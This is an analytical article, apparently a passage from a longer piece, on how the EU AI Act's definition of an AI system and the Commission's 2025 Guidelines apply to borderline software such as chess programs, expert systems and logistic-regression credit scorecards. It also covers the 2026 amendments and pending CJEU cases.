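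Influence between the OECD and the EU also ran in both directions. Sun and colleagues note that the OECD revised its definition partly to support alignment with the EU's ongoing work. They list "explicit or implicit objectives" and inference among the OECD additions that the Act then incorporated, but "infers" was in the Council's text eleven months before the OECD published its revision, and "explicit or implicit objectives" was in Parliament's five months before. "Content" was in the Commission's proposal in 2021. The EU therefore did not simply copy these terms from the published revision. It may have seen early OECD drafts, however, so the dates do not prove who wrote each phrase first. Adding "content" turned out to be useful. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues argue that a definition with this word already covers generative AI, which produces outputs such as text and images.

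Some of the wording resembles older EU texts closely enough to suggest borrowing. In recital 6 of the 2021 proposal, the Commission wrote that a system's outputs influence its environment "in a physical or digital dimension". This probably echoes the expert group, which had written that AI systems act "in the physical or digital dimension", but the phrase is not in the final recital. Recital 12 now explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", which recalls the "some degree of autonomy" of 2018. The case for borrowing is weaker here, because "some degree of" is a common phrase and the expert group had dropped autonomy in between.

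Other parts of the expert group's definition and the Act's look similar but differ in meaning. For the expert group, adapting meant responding to the results of the system's own actions. Recital 12 of the Act uses adaptiveness to mean "self-learning capabilities" that let a system change while in use, and doesn't mention the system's own actions. The expert group also held that humans set an AI system's goals, whereas the Act allows for implicit objectives, which need not be written down, such as those a system learns from its training data.

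The lawmakers acknowledged the influence of the expert group's ethics guidelines much more openly than that of its definition. The Commission had already drawn on the guidelines in the White Paper when it proposed requirements for high-risk AI on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy and human oversight. In recital 27 of the final Act, the lawmakers name the group and its 2019 guidelines and list all seven of its ethical principles, from human oversight to accountability, but they do not mention its definition.

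## 2025 and 2026: which software counts as AI under the final definition

The definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act began to apply on 2 February 2025, along with the Act's bans on certain uses of AI. The Act required the European Commission to explain how to apply the definition, and the Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) that month. It formally adopted them on 29 July 2025. The Guidelines are 12 pages long and, unlike the definition, give many examples of particular systems.

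### Seven elements

The European Commission split the definition into seven elements: a machine basis, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs and influence on the environment.

Most of these exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers anything that computes, including quantum computers and biological systems with computing capacity. Software that waits for a person to type in data still has autonomy, as long as nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. Adaptiveness is optional because of the word "may".

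The Commission also distinguished a building phase, before deployment, from a use phase, after it, and an element doesn't have to be present in both. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails during the building phase is therefore still an AI system, even if it learns nothing in use.

The remaining condition is inference, which the Commission called a "key, indispensable condition" for distinguishing AI from other software. An ordinary payroll program arguably meets every other condition. Engineers normally use "inference" to mean running a finished model on new data, but the Commission also included deriving the model, which happens mainly in the building phase. It accepted two families of techniques for this, both from recital 12: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

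### The four exclusions

Recital 12 excludes "simpler traditional software systems" and systems that automatically follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". From this the European Commission derived four groups of software that may fall outside the definition even though some of it can infer "in a narrow manner":

- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, such as a machine learning model that approximates the behaviour of clouds within a weather simulation
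- basic data processing, such as a database filter that finds all customers who bought a product last month, a standard spreadsheet, or a dashboard of sales figures
- classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding good enough solutions, such as those in a traditional chess program
- simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's

These examples address much of the criticism of the 2021 proposal. Its list of techniques arguably covered searchable databases and ordinary significance tests, which are now clearly outside the definition.

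The Commission's reasons for the exclusions are less convincing than its examples. It excluded a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth, because the system performs about as well as established methods. But the system learns from data, makes decisions and affects its surroundings, so it seems to meet all the conditions of the definition. The Commission also suggested that long use is a sign of basic data processing, but it counts trained spam filters as AI, and they have been used for more than twenty years.

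Rossi, Gennari and colleagues (2025), in *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?*, tried to apply the Guidelines to robotic knees and ankles. Legal scholars in the team interpreted the text, and bioengineers checked their interpretations in about ten hours of workshops. They found that "basic", "simple" and "traditional" have no standard meaning in engineering. They also objected that the Commission excluded simple prediction systems because of their "performance" without explaining whether this means accuracy or behaviour, or how much performance a system can have and still be excluded. The Act defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, but this definition gives no threshold.

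Rossi and colleagues also object to the general reason for the exclusions, which is that the excluded systems have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". They think this refers to self-learning. If so, the Commission counted the lack of self-learning against a system even though the definition makes it optional. They add that adapting differs from learning. For example, a prosthesis that switches to another set of parameters when its wearer reaches the stairs has adapted without learning.

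They had not decided whether their own prosthesis is an AI system. It probably is, because one layer of its control software uses a model trained on the movements of healthy people. By their account, it would then be high-risk, since it is a medical device, and its makers would have to comply with both the AI Act and the medical device rules.

### Chess programs and medical expert systems

The Commission's treatment of logic- and knowledge-based approaches is harder to defend. In paragraph 39 of the Guidelines, it counted "search and optimisation methods" among these approaches, and therefore as AI techniques, but in paragraph 48 it excluded a chess program that uses minimax, which is a search method. Such a program calculates several moves ahead, on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the program. It scores the resulting positions with a formula that people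 wrote, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked largely this way.

Medical expert systems also appear as both AI and non-AI. In paragraph 39, the Commission gives early ones as a "prominent example" of AI. These draw conclusions about a patient's symptoms from knowledge that doctors have encoded. In paragraph 55, it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that rely on predefined rules or on historical or scientific data. The word "certain" keeps the two paragraphs from flatly contradicting each other, but the Commission did not explain how to tell the two kinds of system apart.

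One possible test is whether the program reaches conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance. This would exclude a flowchart that always leads from a given answer to a given treatment, but include a program that combines hundreds of rules to diagnose an unusual case. The test fits the two paragraphs on medicine, but it would also count a minimax program as AI, because such a program finds moves that its programmers never thought of. No simple principle seems to fit all the examples.

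Excluding every system built on human-written rules would conflict with the Act, though it would be tidier. Recital 12 expressly includes logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Article 10 has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems that do not involve training a model, which would be pointless if no such systems counted as AI.

### The dispute over logistic regression

Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. The model multiplies each number describing the borrower by a weight and adds up the results. It turns the sum, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). People choose the formula, and an algorithm finds the weights that best fit past cases.

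The method matters because lenders use it widely and the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) reports that industry representatives repeatedly questioned whether such models are AI during the Commission's consultation.

In paragraph 42, the European Commission excluded systems used to "accelerate and approximate" established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Its reason was that these models have the capacity to infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Under recital 12, however, the capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing", so any system that can infer does go beyond it. Poretschkin and Naeven call the Commission's explanations "a bit confusing". They also point out that fitting a regression is an optimisation, since the algorithm minimises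 the model's error, but that the same is true of fitting any other machine learning model.

It is unclear whether paragraph 42 excludes regression models. The regressions it mentions could be examples of the excluded systems, or of the established methods that those systems speed up. The weather and satellite examples that follow fit the second reading, which does not exclude a credit score. Rossi and colleagues saw no difficulty with the exclusion and took it to cover systems that only perform optimisation. They contrast optimisation with learning from data, but a regression does both.

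The case for treating a fitted regression as AI is stronger. Its weights come from data, which matches recital 12's description of deriving models "from inputs or data". The Act defines training data as data used for "fitting its learnable parameters", and a regression's weights are learnable parameters. It would also be strange for lawmakers to list credit scoring as high-risk and then exempt one of the most common ways of doing it. However, recital 12 excludes simpler traditional software, and the Council's 2022 draft named logistic regression as a machine learning technique but the final Act does not. Lawmakers may have dropped the mention because they disagreed with it or because they wanted fewer examples.

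### Two nearly identical credit scores

Poretschkin and Naeven proposed a scale for how far data, as opposed to people, determine the way a system turns inputs into outputs:

- Level 0: people write all the rules, and data change nothing.
- Level 1: people fix the form of the model, and data set the numbers in it, as in plain logistic regression.
- Level 2: data also select among options that people have listed, such as which variables to include.
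- Level 3: data build the structure itself, either explicitly, as in a decision tree (3a), or implicitly, as when a system compares a new case with the most similar old ones (3b).
- Level 4: data also determine how the system represents its inputs, as in deep neural networks and large language models.

They consider level 0 clearly outside the Act's definition and levels 3 and 4 inside it. Levels 1 and 2 are unclear. The scale doesn't cover logic- and knowledge-based approaches, so it can't be used to classify the chess program.

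To show why this matters, they built two credit scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, training on 70% of the records and testing on the rest. A scorecard gives an applicant points for each characteristic, and in these scorecards every 20 extra points doubled the estimated odds that the applicant would not default. Both sorted characteristics such as income into ranges and gave each range a weight, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its share of non-defaulters to its share of defaulters. In one table, people with monthly incomes of up to 2,692 made up about 13.1% of non-defaulters and 17.6% of defaulters, so that range's weight was ln(0.131/0.176), or about −0.30. A logistic regression then combined the weights.

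For the first scorecard, a decision tree set the boundaries of the ranges by choosing the splits that best separated defaulters from non-defaulters, and software added variables one at a time as long as they improved the results. For the second, the researchers set the boundaries by hand after studying tables of default rates, and kept the variables that passed a fixed test of usefulness. The first scorecard is at level 3a because of the tree, and the second is at level 1.

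The semi-automated and manual scorecards performed almost equally well. The researchers measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The semi-automated scorecard scored 0.8517 and the manual one 0.8502. The gap in average precision, a measure better suited to rare events such as default, was somewhat wider, at 0.3737 against 0.3602. The scorecards were practically the same for some characteristics. For example, one earlier payment that was 30 to 59 days late lowered an applicant's score by 13 points on the semi-automated scorecard and 14 on the manual one.

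If the law requires more than level 1, the first scorecard is a high-risk AI system and the second is ordinary software, although an applicant would hardly notice the difference. A bank could also take a scorecard outside the legal definition of AI by having its staff redraw the ranges. Poretschkin and Naeven think that merging two similar ranges would not be enough, but that replacing all the boundaries would "destroy" the capability to infer. Their view relies on their own rule, which is not in the Act, that a system has the level of its highest-level component. Two scorecards from one dataset are not enough to estimate how often such pairs occur, but they show that the problem can arise with realistic methods.

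The Commission's exclusion of simple prediction systems could produce the opposite result. It covers any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". A hand-made regression performs nearly as well as the semi-automated scorecard, so if the regression counts as such a rule, the scorecard might be excluded too. This reading probably stretches the exclusion too far, since the Commission's examples are mostly simple averages, but nothing in the text rules it out.

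### The case for the Guidelines

The European Commission did not present the Guidelines as a complete test. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission warned against applying the definition "mechanically", asked for each system to be assessed on its architecture and function, and wrote that no exhaustive list is possible. Any short guide to such a broad definition would have awkward borderline cases.

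The Commission also wrote that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. This is nearly right, although Article 4 places a light duty on providers and deployers of all AI systems to address their staff's understanding of AI. Whether a chess program counts as AI therefore makes little practical difference. The question matters more for credit scoring, because the answer decides whether a lender has to meet the full high-risk requirements. Case-by-case assessment is also less useful to a company that has to decide whether its system counts as AI before building it.

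### Five systems under four definitions

The table applies the successive EU definitions to five systems. The last system is a language-model agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. A dagger (†) marks entries that are interpretations. The other entries follow from examples in the documents, except for the credit score under the final Act, where the documents support both answers.

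| | Communication, 2018 | Expert group, April 2019 | Commission proposal, 2021 | AI Act with the Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database filter | only if "intelligent behaviour" adds no further condition† | probably not: no "complex goal"† | arguably yes: a broad reading of "logic- and knowledge-based"† | no |
| Minimax chess program | yes† | yes: chooses the best action by symbolic rules† | yes: the list includes search methods† | no |
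| Logistic-regression credit score | unclear† | probably yes: learns a numeric model† | yes: the list includes statistical approaches† | disputed |
| Trained spam filter | yes | yes: learns a numeric model† | yes: the list includes machine learning† | yes |
| Language-model agent | yes† | yes† | yes: the user sets the objectives† | yes† |

The spam filter and the agent count as AI under every version of the definition. The Commission's Guidelines mention language models but not agents, though an agent built on a language model clearly meets the definition's inference requirement.

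Only the older techniques changed status. The chess program is the clearest case, since it fits the first three definitions well and only the Guidelines exclude it. Without the Guidelines, one could easily argue that it falls under Article 3(1), because recital 12 includes systems that infer from a "symbolic representation of the task to be solved".

### The position in December 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change its definition of AI. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, which may be why accounts of the adoption date differ. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also reports. Its only changes to Article 3 were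 to revise the definition of a "safety component" and to add definitions of small and medium-sized companies and of slightly larger ones. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows Article 3(1) unchanged.

The lawmakers did narrow the Act in other ways. Under the new rules, AI that only provides convenience or improves efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety, so fewer products will be high-risk. The lawmakers also weakened Article 4, which no longer requires companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*, an independent online guide, the high-risk duties for listed uses start 16 months later than planned. Credit scoring is one of those uses, so the dispute over logistic regression will not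 fully affect lenders until December 2027.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the Guidelines. Poretschkin and Naeven still treated the 2025 text as current in June 2026.

The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the definition either. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identified two cases, both from the Sofia District Court, as probably the first in any EU court to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) reports that in the first, C-806/24, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the company's automatic fee calculation fell under the Act's right to an explanation. None of the 17 questions in the official notice, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025),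 concerns the definition of an AI system. The notice's four references to "Article 3(1)" are to a consumer protection directive, not to the Act's definition. If the company's software only multiplies usage by a tariff, it is basic data processing under the Guidelines.

The second case, C-245/25, is more likely to produce a ruling on the definition. The Bulgarian court asked whether a "high-risk AI system" includes software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" and helps an expert write a report for a judge. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending and describes the software as doing actuarial arithmetic, but MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes it as simulating a road accident from data the expert enters. Software of either kind could run entirely on fixed formulas, and would then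 probably not be AI. None of the ten questions cites Article 3(1), but software has to be an AI system before it can be a high-risk one, so the judges could address the definition in their answer. They could also avoid it by deciding that an expert's software is not among the listed high-risk uses, or that the Act did not yet apply.

The Court's earlier judgment in a data protection case about the credit agency SCHUFA offers a weak hint about how it might treat credit scores. It held that calculating a probability can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly on" the result. EU Law Radar suggests applying the same reasoning to the expert's software. The Court was interpreting a different law and did not consider what AI is, but it looked at the score's effect on the borrower rather than how the work was formally divided between the agency and the bank. A court taking the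 same approach to Article 3(1) would be reluctant to treat two almost identical scorecards differently because of who set the income ranges.
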